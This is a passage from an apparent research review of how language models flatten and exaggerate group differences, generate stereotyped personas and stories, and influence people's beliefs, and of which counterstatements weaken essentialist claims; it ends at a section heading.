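The models' answers also varied less than people's, for all four models on every question and almost every measure. In 100 replies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. An answer that just 3% of people would give has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 replies, so the models almost never took the other two positions. Part of the gap in positions covered could come from the scoring, because participants classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models'. But the models' answers also varied less on the measures based on the text itself.

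A made-up example shows what flattening does and why it is easy to miss. Suppose that a group's members and a model imitating them rate a policy from 1 to 5:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Flattened model | 2% | 8% | 80% | 8% | 2% |

The average is 3 in both rows, but the variance drops from 1.2 to 0.32. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the model was a perfect substitute. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reviews 52 empirical papers that use models in place of people and finds that 35 of them checked only the average answer to each question.

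Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the more likely answer. The example casts doubt on this. Models are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. If the model had to predict these group members' ratings, giving each rating its true percentage would score 1.47, and the flattened percentages would score 1.88. Training of this kind therefore penalises flattening, at least when the training data include a fair sample of the group's answers.

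Post-training seems a likelier cause. Rewarding a model for one kind of answer makes it more likely to keep giving that kind, and Wang and colleagues suspect something like this happened with the two GPT models, whose answers were especially flat. One of the small models was fine-tuned on examples from which its makers had removed moralising answers, and its answers were flat too, so training models to be cautious can't be the whole explanation. None of the four was a pure text predictor, so the study can't show whether post-training causes the flattening. The cause matters because Wang and colleagues expect flattening to last for as long as models learn by predicting text. If post-training is responsible, developers could reduce flattening without giving up that method.

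Users can do little to make a model's answers as varied as people's. They can raise its temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less probable words, but at a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was writing nonsense and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

### When identity explains too much

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, describe their main result as the opposite of flattening. By flattening they mean blurring the differences between groups, and they found that models exaggerate those differences. This is compatible with less variety inside each group, and the two can even be the same error. Their measure is

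$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups}+\text{variance within groups}}$$

which is the share of all the variation in answers that group membership accounts for. Take two groups of equal size whose average ratings are 2.8 and 3.2, each with the variance of 1.2 from the table. Membership accounts for 3% of the variation. If a model gets both averages right but flattens each group to a variance of 0.32, the share rises to 11%. If it also moves the averages apart, to 2.5 and 3.5, the share is 44%.

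Chen and colleagues compared answers simulated by four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real answers from a long-running American survey and from a survey of values in 63 countries. In an extreme case, political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but as much as 67% among simulated ones. Across all the American questions, the simulated figure exceeded the real one by a median of 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the form of the prompt. The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were at least as prone to it as the smallest. No model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of the most common answers among people with the same demographics.

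Such errors can lead to bad decisions. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to find the group that held a view most strongly, they picked the wrong group in at least half the cases.

How much a model exaggerates also depends on the task. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) used inkblots and abstract art, about which no group has a well-known opinion. People and two small models described what they saw and predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or introverts, would see. A model then guessed from the descriptions alone which of two groups each belonged to, with chance at 50%.

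People's group could be identified from their own descriptions 46% to 60% of the time. When people predicted what a group would see, the group could be identified 57% to 79% of the time, so people, like the models, exaggerate group differences. When the models answered as a group member, identification was close to chance for politics and gender in GPT-4o mini, and much higher for introverts and extroverts. When the models predicted what a group would see, the group could be identified 71% to 99.9% of the time. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination" because the predictions had little to do with how the groups really differed. Further training on the participants' own answers did not eliminate it.

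In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 193 human raters with five open models on 50 combinations of identities. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and straight white men more positively. The personas that Cheng and colleagues collected, by contrast, were glowing. The tasks may explain the difference, since a self-description invites praise and a rating does not. The human raters may also have been polite rather than sincere, which would make the gap between models and people look larger than it is.

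### Essentialism in the prompt

Wang and colleagues also argue that people who ask a model to answer as a Black woman, then as a white man, to get a range of opinions are assuming that race and gender are what make opinions differ. In their view, this treats the identities as rigid and innate. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists "essentializing identities" among researchers' mistakes with simulated participants. In replies to a friend's post, GPT-4 opened with phrases like "Hey girl!" when answering as a Black woman and with "Hey buddy" when answering as a white man.

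Naming an identity does not commit anyone to essentialism. Pollsters record people's race without thinking that race fixes their opinions from birth, and a researcher could expect Black and white respondents to differ because of how others treat them. Naming an identity in a prompt is essentialist only if the person writing the prompt, or someone reading the result, also thinks the difference is inherent to the people in the group.

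Wang and colleagues gave models tasks such as imagining the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. They prompted the models with demographic identities, political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and short random biographies. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without the demographic prompts. The random biographies generally produced the most variety, except in one of the small models, where star signs and personality types did well. If a star sign can make a model's answers more varied, the variety that a racial label produces isn't evidence that race matters to the question.

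### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

Most of the models in these studies are old. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt asked for a short story in one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, and specified one fact about the main character. Three other models then recorded what else each story revealed about that character. The prompts were in ten languages and produced about 650,000 stories.

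The researchers measured each association by its lift, which is how common a trait is among characters with a given attribute, divided by how common it is among all characters:

$$\mathrm{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters worked in finance and 25% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically reliable and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

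Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 that the raters did not consider harmful. All 23 models placed non-binary characters disproportionately in the arts, and 12 placed Jewish characters disproportionately in finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests that they have a common origin, probably overlapping training text and similar post-training. More capable models did no better. Several of these models score almost perfectly on older tests in which they only have to recognise a stereotype.

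The method probably understates stereotypes about women. If half of all characters are women, a job can reach a lift of 2 only if every character who holds it is a woman. If a model made 90% of its secretaries women, the method would not detect the association. On the other hand, some associations that raters called harmful, such as the one between being poor and being disabled, may simply reflect real statistics. The raters were also mostly white and all lived in Britain, so they may have missed stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise.

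The stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. For example, models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. A developer who tests a model only in English will not find such associations. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

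### Personas beside the people they imitate

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared each generated persona with a real person. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, on topics including their average day and their hopes. They then gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 each participant's race and had the models answer the same questions. In further rounds they added age, then gender, and finally occupation, nationality and relationship status. Each model generated one persona per participant at each of the four levels of detail, for a total of 1,512.

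The researchers calculated the log-odds score with white personas as the reference. The words "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz" marked the Hispanic personas, while the words that marked the real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "hope". The American Indian personas featured ancestors and elders, while the American Indian participants wrote about business and helping. The white personas included the words "hiking" and "honesty".

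The results on sameness agree with those of Lee and colleagues. When the models were given only a person's race, the white personas scored 1.684 for diversity of meaning, the Asian personas 1.110 and the American Indian personas 1.101. Real participants of every race scored between 1.857 and 1.974. These values are higher than the paper's printed formula allows, so only the comparisons between them are informative. The low-scoring groups may therefore look uniform only because the models write about them uniformly.

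Giving the model the full profile raised the personas' average diversity from 1.621 to 1.713, closing about a third of the gap to the human average of 1.910. Words about race and heritage remained prominent even when the profile also included the person's job and relationship status.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compares ten AI-generated personas with ten written by experts in human-computer interaction. Participants found the generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more stereotypical and unrealistically positive.

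### Does naming an identity invite the stereotype?

The comparison with real participants was not quite fair, because the models' prompts mentioned race and the survey questions didn't. A prompt that specifies only an Asian woman gives a model little to use except what it associates with Asian women. People given such a prompt do much the same. In the study by Kambhatla and colleagues, the most stereotyped descriptions came from participants who had to imagine being Black, not from those describing themselves. On this view, the studies of personas show how models respond to a request for a stereotype and provide little evidence of how they write the rest of the time.

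The objection explains some of the results but not all. Cheng and colleagues named an identity in every prompt, including those for white men. One generated white man worried about sunburn, while a generated Asian woman had eyes that held the secrets of her ancestry. Naming an identity can't by itself explain that difference. It also doesn't always produce a stereotype, as GPT-4o mini's inkblot descriptions show. Even where the objection holds, it doesn't justify using synthetic users, because people create them by giving the model an identity.

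Stereotypes also appear when the prompt does not name the group they concern. In StereoTales, when prompts gave a character an administrative job but no gender, models disproportionately made the character a woman in all ten languages. OLMo 3's stories about carpenters and nurses also followed gender stereotypes when the prompt did not specify a gender.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) compares the two kinds of prompt. Straattaal is a way of speaking Dutch that people associate with young city-dwellers from migrant families. Models made the same association even when the test named neither Straattaal nor any social group, and made it more strongly when the test named them. A model could therefore pick up a cue to a job applicant's background from the way they write, even if the application never mentions it.

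## Whether people take up a model's stereotypes: the first-impression experiments

A few experiments have tested whether people adopt the stereotypes in a model's output. In the most direct of these, people judged strangers' characters from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI system.

### Judging strangers with advice

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. In the first half of each session, participants saw 24 faces, 12 of men and 12 of women, and picked the traits that best fitted their first impression of each person. In the second half, they did the same for 24 new faces, but an AI system appeared to give them advice, which they could ignore. All the faces were of young white adults, so that stereotypes about race and age would not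 interfere.

The measure of bias came from earlier ratings of the 48 traits on the list. Raters had placed each trait on a five-point scale, from strongly associated with the female stereotype at the low end to strongly associated with the male stereotype at the high end. A participant's bias is

$$B=\bar g_{\text{men}}-\bar g_{\text{women}}$$

where $\bar g_{\text{men}}$ is the average rating of the traits they chose for men's faces and $\bar g_{\text{women}}$ is the average for women's. Zero means that they described both sexes in equally masculine terms, and a negative score means that they reversed the stereotype. Before receiving any advice, every group in every experiment had a positive score.

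The first two experiments used no AI system. Each face came with six traits (two masculine, two neutral and two feminine), and participants chose two. In the second half, the computer highlighted two of the six according to a fixed rule that depended on the participant's group. One group always saw masculine traits highlighted for men and feminine traits for women, and another always saw the opposite. The first experiment also had two milder groups, in which one of the highlighted traits was neutral. The second experiment dropped the milder groups and put about twice as many people in each remaining group.

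For the third and fourth experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the advice. The researchers gave it three traits at a time and asked for a character description of about 30 words, with no gendered pronouns or physical details, so that any description could accompany any face. GPT-3.5 never saw the photographs. In the third experiment, it was told to use the exact trait words, but its descriptions included only about 2.3 of the three on average. In the fourth, the wording was unrestricted. Both experiments also had a group whose descriptions were based on neutral traits, and participants now chose three traits from nine.

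Advice that reinforced the stereotypes increased participants' bias in all four experiments, and advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed it. The effects were very large. In the second experiment, the two groups ended up 2.59 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person given reinforcing advice would show more bias than a random person given challenging advice about 97 times in 100.

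Neutral descriptions removed the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where participants chose the neutral traits less often. The fourth experiment's masculine descriptions contained only about one of their three trait words, yet the bias carried over about as strongly as before, which shows that people were not simply matching words.

### Is reinforcing advice more persuasive?

Allan and colleagues also calculated how much of the advice's bias carried over into participants' choices by dividing each participant's bias in the second half by the bias of the advice. A score of 1 would mean that a participant's choices were exactly as stereotyped, or as counter-stereotyped, as the advice.

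| Experiment | Participants | Form of advice | Reinforcing | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Two highlighted traits | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 191 | Two highlighted traits | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 192 | GPT-3.5, told to use the trait words | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 196 | GPT-3.5, free wording | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Reinforcing advice scored higher in every experiment, but the gap was statistically reliable only in the first two. The researchers conclude that reinforcing advice spreads more easily, and that GPT-3.5's sentences made challenging advice more persuasive than highlighting alone had.

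The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the calculation measures bias from zero and participants did not start at zero. Suppose that the advice has a bias of 2.0 in either direction, that participants start with a bias of 0.2, and that both kinds of advice move them by 0.7. Reinforcing advice takes them to 0.9, which is 0.45 of the advice's bias. Challenging advice takes them to −0.5, which is 0.25 of it. The two scores differ by about as much as they did in the first two experiments, even though both kinds of advice moved participants equally far. A fair comparison would require subtracting each group's starting bias.

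The second conclusion is based on comparing the second and third experiments, whose results differed by 0.46 standard deviations for challenging advice and did not differ for reinforcing advice. But the participants came from different panels, and their average age was 52 in the second experiment and under 40 in the third.

In all four experiments, participants accepted advice about women equally often whether or not it fitted the stereotype, but accepted advice about men less often when it was counter-stereotypical. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of work on gender equality have challenged stereotypes of women and left those of men largely alone. That seems plausible, but the count of accepted advice includes traits that participants would have picked anyway, so the same pattern would appear if their unaided choices were already more stereotyped for men.

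### Following advice without believing it

The advice stayed on the screen while participants made their choices, and they never judged faces without it afterwards. The experiments therefore show that people follow stereotyped advice, but not that they adopt the stereotype and would still apply it without the advice.

By the end of the session, participants who had received challenging advice were describing men in more feminine terms than women. They are very unlikely to have come to believe, within about 20 minutes, that men are the more feminine sex. They were probably deferring to the system, and with good reason, since a photograph gives almost no evidence of whether a stranger is cheerful or ambitious. If deference explains these reversals, it could also explain most of the increase in bias.

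Deference can still do harm. If a recruiter follows a model's advice about a job applicant, the effect on the applicant is the same whether or not the recruiter believes it. But the worry about readers' beliefs is that a stereotype outlasts the conversation, and testing that requires measuring what people think when the model isn't helping them.

### Judgements made before the advice arrives

Glickman and Sharot (2024) designed such a measure in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In their main task, which did not involve social groups, fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of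 the time.

The reason for the exaggeration applies well beyond faces. A classifier has to give one answer and is trained to be right as often as possible. If 53% of the training answers are "sad" and the pictures contain no useful clue, always answering "sad" is wrong 47% of the time, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time is wrong 49.8% of the time. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the classifier on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every set sad. When they trained it on correct answers with the same small tilt, it reproduced the tilt without enlarging it. So a slight prejudice in noisy human judgements can become a strong one in a system trained to predict them. A language model that samples words according to their probabilities need not exaggerate this way, but one that always chooses the most likely word could.

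New participants then worked alongside the classifier for 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer, which participants gave before seeing the classifier's. Participants called 49.9% of the sets sad before the interaction, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the classifier, and 61.4% in the last block.

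Other groups worked with answers from people instead of the classifier, or received a false account of where the answers came from:

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers called the source | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | Increase in "sad" first answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Classifier | A person | 17% | 3.9 |
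| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9 (not reliable) |

The last two columns show different patterns. How often participants gave way depended mostly on whether they thought the answers came from an AI system. But participants who saw the classifier's answers labelled as human shifted their own first answers more than those who saw people's answers labelled as AI, despite giving way only about half as often. The classifier's answers leaned further towards "sad", so there was more bias to pick up. Glickman and Sharot did not test this difference, but it suggests that how often people take advice is a poor estimate of how much their own judgement has moved.

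A second task gave similar results. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and one system overestimated it by about 25 points. Participants' own estimates, which they again made before seeing the system's, went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a longer version with only the biased system, they averaged 5 points too high. People who worked with an accurate system became more accurate by a similar margin, but they believed the accurate system had influenced them more than the biased one.

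Some participants may instead have been trying to anticipate the system's answer, since they knew it would come next. The change would then be a habit confined to the session. Sadness and moving dots are also subjects on which most people have no settled views, unlike women's abilities.

### Who looks like a financial manager?

The last of Glickman and Sharot's main experiments dealt with race and gender and used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. In the United States, 44.3% of financial managers are men of any race.

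In an experiment with 100 people, participants repeatedly saw six faces (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and did the task again without the pictures. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% after. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

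This result comes much closer to showing a changed belief than the trait experiments do, because the pictures were gone when people chose. The change is modest, at 0.46 standard deviations more than in the comparison group. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since they saw pictures of financial managers and were then asked to pick them out. The belief is also only about who holds a job, and a person can learn from pictures that most financial managers are white men and attribute that entirely to who gets hired.

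### Pictures of physicists and the idea of brilliance

An experiment with a less obvious connection between the pictures and the test gave a different result. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, had 1,881 Americans try what they said was a new image generator. Participants chose job titles such as physicist, engineer, nurse and librarian from a menu, and saw four pictures for each of 12 jobs. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled how many were of women.

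Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words. A positive score means someone sorted faster when words for men shared a key with words such as "genius" than when words for women did, which indicates a stronger association between men and brilliance. The researchers also asked participants directly whether men were more likely to be brilliant.

In the first study, people who had seen only pictures of objects, such as books and birds, scored 0.20. Those who had seen four stereotypical pictures for every job scored 0.18, and those who had seen at least three out of four scored 0.15. Stereotyped pictures therefore did not strengthen the association, though the margin of error allows for a small increase, of up to about 0.16 standard deviations with four stereotypical pictures and 0.09 with at least three.

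Counter-stereotypical pictures, in which every physicist was a woman and every nurse a man, lowered the score to 0.10. This was a reliable difference of 0.29 standard deviations, but the effect was weaker in the next two studies. In the second study, people who saw these pictures scored 0.11. The difference from the 0.18 of people who saw no pictures was only just reliable, and the difference from the 0.15 of those who saw objects was not reliable. In the third study, the counter-stereotypical group scored 0.17, slightly higher than the 0.14 for objects. Averaging the three comparisons with the object pictures gives an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations.

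The third study took place in February 2025, shortly after the American presidential inauguration, and Sim and colleagues suggest that people may have been tired of news about diversity and AI. This is a guess, and chance could explain the failure equally well.

The direct questions showed no effect of the pictures on people's belief that men are more brilliant. People who used image generators more often did hold more sexist views, but this is a correlation, and frequent users may differ from other people in many other ways.

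Sim and colleagues suggest that stereotyped pictures had no effect because people already associated men with brilliance, and a few dozen more pictures added little. If that is right, pictures would also have little effect on most other familiar stereotypes, which fits the doubt about whether the Zarpies experiments apply to groups that people know. But Glickman and Sharot's participants must also have arrived with ideas about financial managers, and pictures still affected them. A simpler explanation is that the studies tested different things. Glickman and Sharot tested people on the job they had just seen in pictures, while Sim and colleagues tested them on a general trait that none of the pictures mentioned, so participants would have had to infer "men are brilliant" from "physicists are men".

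Older research on image searches suggests a larger effect. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw more stereotyped results for a job favoured men more in hiring decisions. They also cite work by Guilbeault and others that linked stereotyped images on Google to greater gender bias in both direct questions and implicit tests.

### When the chatbot states the stereotype

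Only one set of experiments tested whether people believe a stereotype that a chatbot states outright. In *Stereo-Typing*, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2025) had 990 people use a chatbot that endorsed the false claim that men outperform women in mathematics. For some of them, the answer appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing. Women who saw this typing animation believed the claim more than women who saw the claim without it.

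The group's later paper, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, reports a narrower conclusion from four experiments with 2,774 American adults. Lifelike features made politically conservative women rate the claim about mathematics as more accurate, but did not have this effect on liberal women or conservative men. The conservative women who saw the lifelike version tended to attribute more of a mind to the chatbot and to trust it more, and these differences statistically accounted for the effect.

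In the fourth experiment, the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe. This time the researchers found an indirect effect on liberal women, which they estimated through how human and how trustworthy the chatbot seemed. Such an effect can appear even when the average belief is the same in both groups, so it is weaker evidence than the result for conservative women. The researchers speculate that a woman comes to believe a stereotype when it both fits her politics and threatens her sense of herself as a woman. They recommend that developers make chatbots seem less human.

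Unlike the trait experiments, these experiments measured belief, but they answer a narrower question than the later paper's title may suggest. The chatbot stated the stereotype to every reader, and only its manner differed. The results show that a lifelike manner makes some readers more likely to believe a stereotype. Estimating the harm done by the statement itself would require a comparison with readers to whom the chatbot never mentioned the stereotype, and the experiments had no such group.

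### How long the effects last

Very little is known about how long the bias lasts. Allan and colleagues did no later test. Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to find out whether it lasts, and add that even a temporary effect could matter when so many people use these systems. Sim and colleagues retested some participants from their first study about ten weeks later, but the results are not in the main paper. The retest could reveal little about lasting harm anyway, because the stereotyped pictures had not raised participants' bias in that first study.

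The sizes of the effects give some reason to expect them to fade. They are very large when the advice is on the screen, moderate when people answer a closely related question soon afterwards, and small or absent when the test concerns a general association. The experiments differ in too many ways for this to be more than a rough pattern, but it fits the idea that people mostly defer to a system and retain only part of what it tells them. Repetition could instead strengthen the effects. In Glickman and Sharot's main task, bias kept growing over 300 trials, and someone who uses a chatbot every day will soon pass that number.

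### How realistic the output was

The two experiments that used real images came closest to ordinary use. For each job in Sim and colleagues' study, at least three quarters of the pictures Stable Diffusion XL produced were of the stereotypical sex. Only 2% of its software developers were women, compared with about 20% in the American workforce. Participants who saw stereotyped pictures therefore saw roughly what an ordinary user would have seen in the spring of 2024.

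The text was much less realistic. Allan and colleagues chose the traits themselves and made every description lean the same way, so their results show how people respond to an adviser that consistently stereotypes, but not how often they would encounter one. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Williams-Ceci and colleagues needed a chatbot that would endorse a false claim about women, and post-training teaches models to avoid such claims.

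Current models are more likely to convey a stereotype through a story, such as one in which the carpenter is a man and the secretary a woman, than to assert it outright. Such a story might influence readers less than an assertion because it makes no claim, or more because those who would dispute the claim have nothing to dispute. None of these experiments tested stories. The 650,000 stories in StereoTales would suit such a test, since raters have already judged which of their associations are harmful.

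### The missing test of essentialist belief

No published experiment appears to have measured people's essentialist beliefs on an established scale after they read text from a language model. None of the four research groups asked a question like the one about the Zarpie baby raised by other people.

*Beyond Mars and Venus* describes the development of a suitable scale, the Gender Essentialism Scale. Its designers began with 31 candidate statements and focused on how people explain differences between women and men. Someone who thinks men do better at mathematics because of how schools treat girls could agree with Williams-Ceci and colleagues' chatbot and still score low on it.

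Researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, have given such tests to models. *Using Cognitive Psychology to Probe AI Social Bias*, a student project, compared 150 answers from GPT-4 with those of 161 people on a scale of social essentialism, which measures belief that groups have natural, unchangeable boundaries and that their members are alike. A model's answers may indicate what its text is likely to convey, but they don't show whether readers accept it.

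An experiment on readers would not be hard to design, because psychologists already run similar ones with other kinds of text. *Gender difference in self-reported empathy* randomly assigned participants to read one of two invented news articles, which attributed differences between men and women either to chromosomes or to the environment. A new experiment could replace the articles with chatbot answers. One group could read a model's ordinary answers to questions such as why most nurses are women, while another read its answers on an unrelated subject. Both groups would complete the Gender Essentialism Scale immediately afterwards and again some weeks later.

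The main obstacle is the number of participants required. Sim and colleagues calculated that they needed 176 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. A few paragraphs of ordinary text could quite possibly have only half that effect, and detecting it would take about 700 people in each group.

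## Wording that weakens essentialist claims: counterstatements and structural explanations

Developers can influence how a chatbot replies to a user who says that women are vain, and how it phrases its own claims about groups. Computer scientists have mostly studied the replies, which they call counterstatements, while psychologists have mostly studied the claims.

### Five replies to "Women are vain"

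Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, turned the countering of essentialist beliefs into a task for language models. Their system splits a stereotype into a group ("women"), a relation ("are") and a quality ("vain"), and puts the pieces into templates. Each reply opens with "Actually, this is a generalization about women" and continues in one of five ways:

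| Kind of counterstatement | Reply to "Women are vain" |
|---|---|
| Exceptions by individual | Taylor Swift, Sarah Palin and Scarlett Johansson are not vain. |
| Exceptions by subgroup | Businesswomen and female athletes are not vain. |
| Another group | Men can also be vain. |
| People in general | Lots of people can be vain. |
| Call for tolerance | All groups of people deserve tolerance. |

GPT-3 suggested the individuals and subgroups, and a second model ranked them by how likely the resulting sentences were to be true and relevant. The three famous women are actual suggestions from the system, but it often did worse. For a stereotype about Ethiopians, it offered Kenyan marathon runners, Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as individual exceptions.

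Allaway and colleagues call the third and fourth replies broadening. Unlike exceptions, which challenge how common vanity is among women, broadening challenges the idea that vanity sets women apart. This difference could matter, based on the equation for how acceptable people find a generic. Suppose someone thinks half of women are vain and gives vanity a cue validity of 1 for women. If broadening lowers the cue validity to 0, the generic becomes 0.66 points less acceptable. For exceptions to produce the same drop, the person would have to lower their estimate of how many women are vain from 50% to 28%, and naming three celebrities is unlikely to change it that much. This is only an illustration, because the equation describes ratings of different sentences, not people changing their minds.

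Neither kind of reply is about causes, so someone can agree that men are vain too and still believe that women are born vain.

### What the annotators preferred

To compare the five replies, Allaway and colleagues used 227 online posts, each paired with the stereotype it implied. Annotators had written out these stereotypes for an earlier dataset, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of its three annotators had used exactly the same words. The pairs covered 25 groups, but more than half were about Black people or women.

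Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, played the role of a content moderator and picked the most and second most effective replies. They saw only the post in one setting, only the stereotype in another, and both in the third. Three workers judged each pair in each setting.

"Lots of people" was the most popular reply, as both first and second choice. The call for tolerance was the next most common first choice, although it does not address the stereotype. Exceptions were the least popular. Workers had marked many of the exceptions as incorrect, but excluding those did not change the ranking. When the stereotype was stated explicitly, "lots of people" became more popular and the call for tolerance became less popular.

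These results show which replies the workers preferred. Nobody measured readers' beliefs before or after a reply, so the paper's claim that broadening is "much more effective" than counter-evidence goes beyond its data. The workers were also mostly white and mostly male, unlike most of the people the stereotypes were about.

Workers who agreed with the stereotype they were shown liked the wording "lots of people" even more than the others did. Broadening may appeal to the people who most need persuading, or these workers may equally not have felt contradicted, since somebody who thinks women are vain can also accept that lots of people are.

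### From preference to measured effect

In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of reply to stereotypes on 1,247 people in the United States. Everyone read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. One group read only about neutral subjects, such as hiking. For the other three groups, five of the exchanges began with a stereotype about women, such as that they are bad at science or driving. One of these groups saw noncommittal replies to the stereotypes, another saw broadening replies, and the third saw replies that gave contrary facts. ChatGPT wrote the replies.

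Participants then took an implicit association test, which measured how strongly they linked women with family and men with careers. They also answered direct questions, such as whether women are as capable of logical thought as men. Those who had seen broadening or contrary facts also rated the replies.

They rated both kinds about 64 out of 100 for effectiveness, but neither kind reliably changed the average score on the implicit test or the answers to the direct questions. Unchallenged stereotypes did not reliably change implicit bias either, similar to what Sim and colleagues found with stereotyped pictures.

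Kiritchenko and colleagues emphasise differences between age groups. Among people over 35, those who had read contrary facts showed less implicit bias than those who had read neutral exchanges. If the replies had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Younger women showed more bias after contrary facts, and Kiritchenko and colleagues call this difference significant, but it would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. There are also 18 comparisons, because each of the two kinds of reply can be compared with the neutral exchanges in the whole sample, each sex, each age group and each combination of sex and age. About one of the 18 should pass the 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for a backlash among younger women is therefore weak, and the finding of a benefit for older people needs to be repeated.

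The replies may also have been too poor to work. The broadening reply to the claim that women are bad at science was directed at a stereotype nobody had stated, "that all individuals who struggle with science are inherently bad at it". A current model would probably write more coherent replies. Replies about driving or science also may not affect results on a test about families and careers.

None of these measures assessed how people explain differences between women and men, but experiments with children come closer. Foster-Hanson, Leslie and Rhodes (2022), in *Speaking of Kinds*, tested how 497 children aged four to seven responded to corrections of generics about invented groups, animals and gender. Narrowing a claim to one individual made children less likely to think that the category could explain what its members are like. Broadening a claim about gender to a wider category was the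 only correction that weakened children's support for gender norms. Neither correction changed their beliefs about whether traits are inherited.

Flatly denying a generalisation about a group seems to be worse than narrowing it to an individual. Rhodes and colleagues describe an experiment in which one speaker said that Zarpies have striped hair and another answered either "No they don't!" or "No, this Zarpie has striped hair". Children essentialised Zarpies more after the flat denial. The two speakers had not agreed on anything that Zarpies have in common, but both had talked about them as a kind. A chatbot that replies "Women are not vain" also talks about women as a kind, though adults may be less susceptible to the effect than children.

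### Matching the reply to the claim

"All women are vain" and "Women are born vain" need different answers, because a counterexample such as a modest woman or a vain man affects each claim differently. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) tried giving models information about such differences. They used 496 hateful messages in English, with human translations into Spanish and Italian. Three native speakers of each language labelled the type of trait in each stereotype and the scope of the claim. Scope was universal (no exceptions), majority (a statistical or generic claim) or essentialist (an inherent or fixed trait). In English, 339 messages made majority claims, 89 made essentialist claims and 47 made universal claims.

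The researchers then had open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters write replies based on the message alone, the message with its implied stereotype written out, the message with the labels, or all three. Other people and three language models rated the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Replies scored higher for specificity, cogency, factuality and effectiveness when the models received the stereotype than when they received the message alone. This held in all three languages and for both implied and explicit stereotypes.

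As in the study by Allaway and colleagues, raters scored "effectiveness" by estimating whether a reply would reduce hateful attitudes and persuade bystanders. Two of the three models used as judges had also written replies. "Factuality" meant the number of specific facts in a reply, so a reply with many false claims could score well.

The labels have another weakness for countering essentialism. They would class "Women are nurturing" as a majority claim because it is a generic, but the Zarpies experiments show that people can hear a generic as a claim about a group's nature. A model that follows the label might dispute how many women are nurturing without challenging the idea that women are nurturing by nature.

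### Explaining a trait by circumstances

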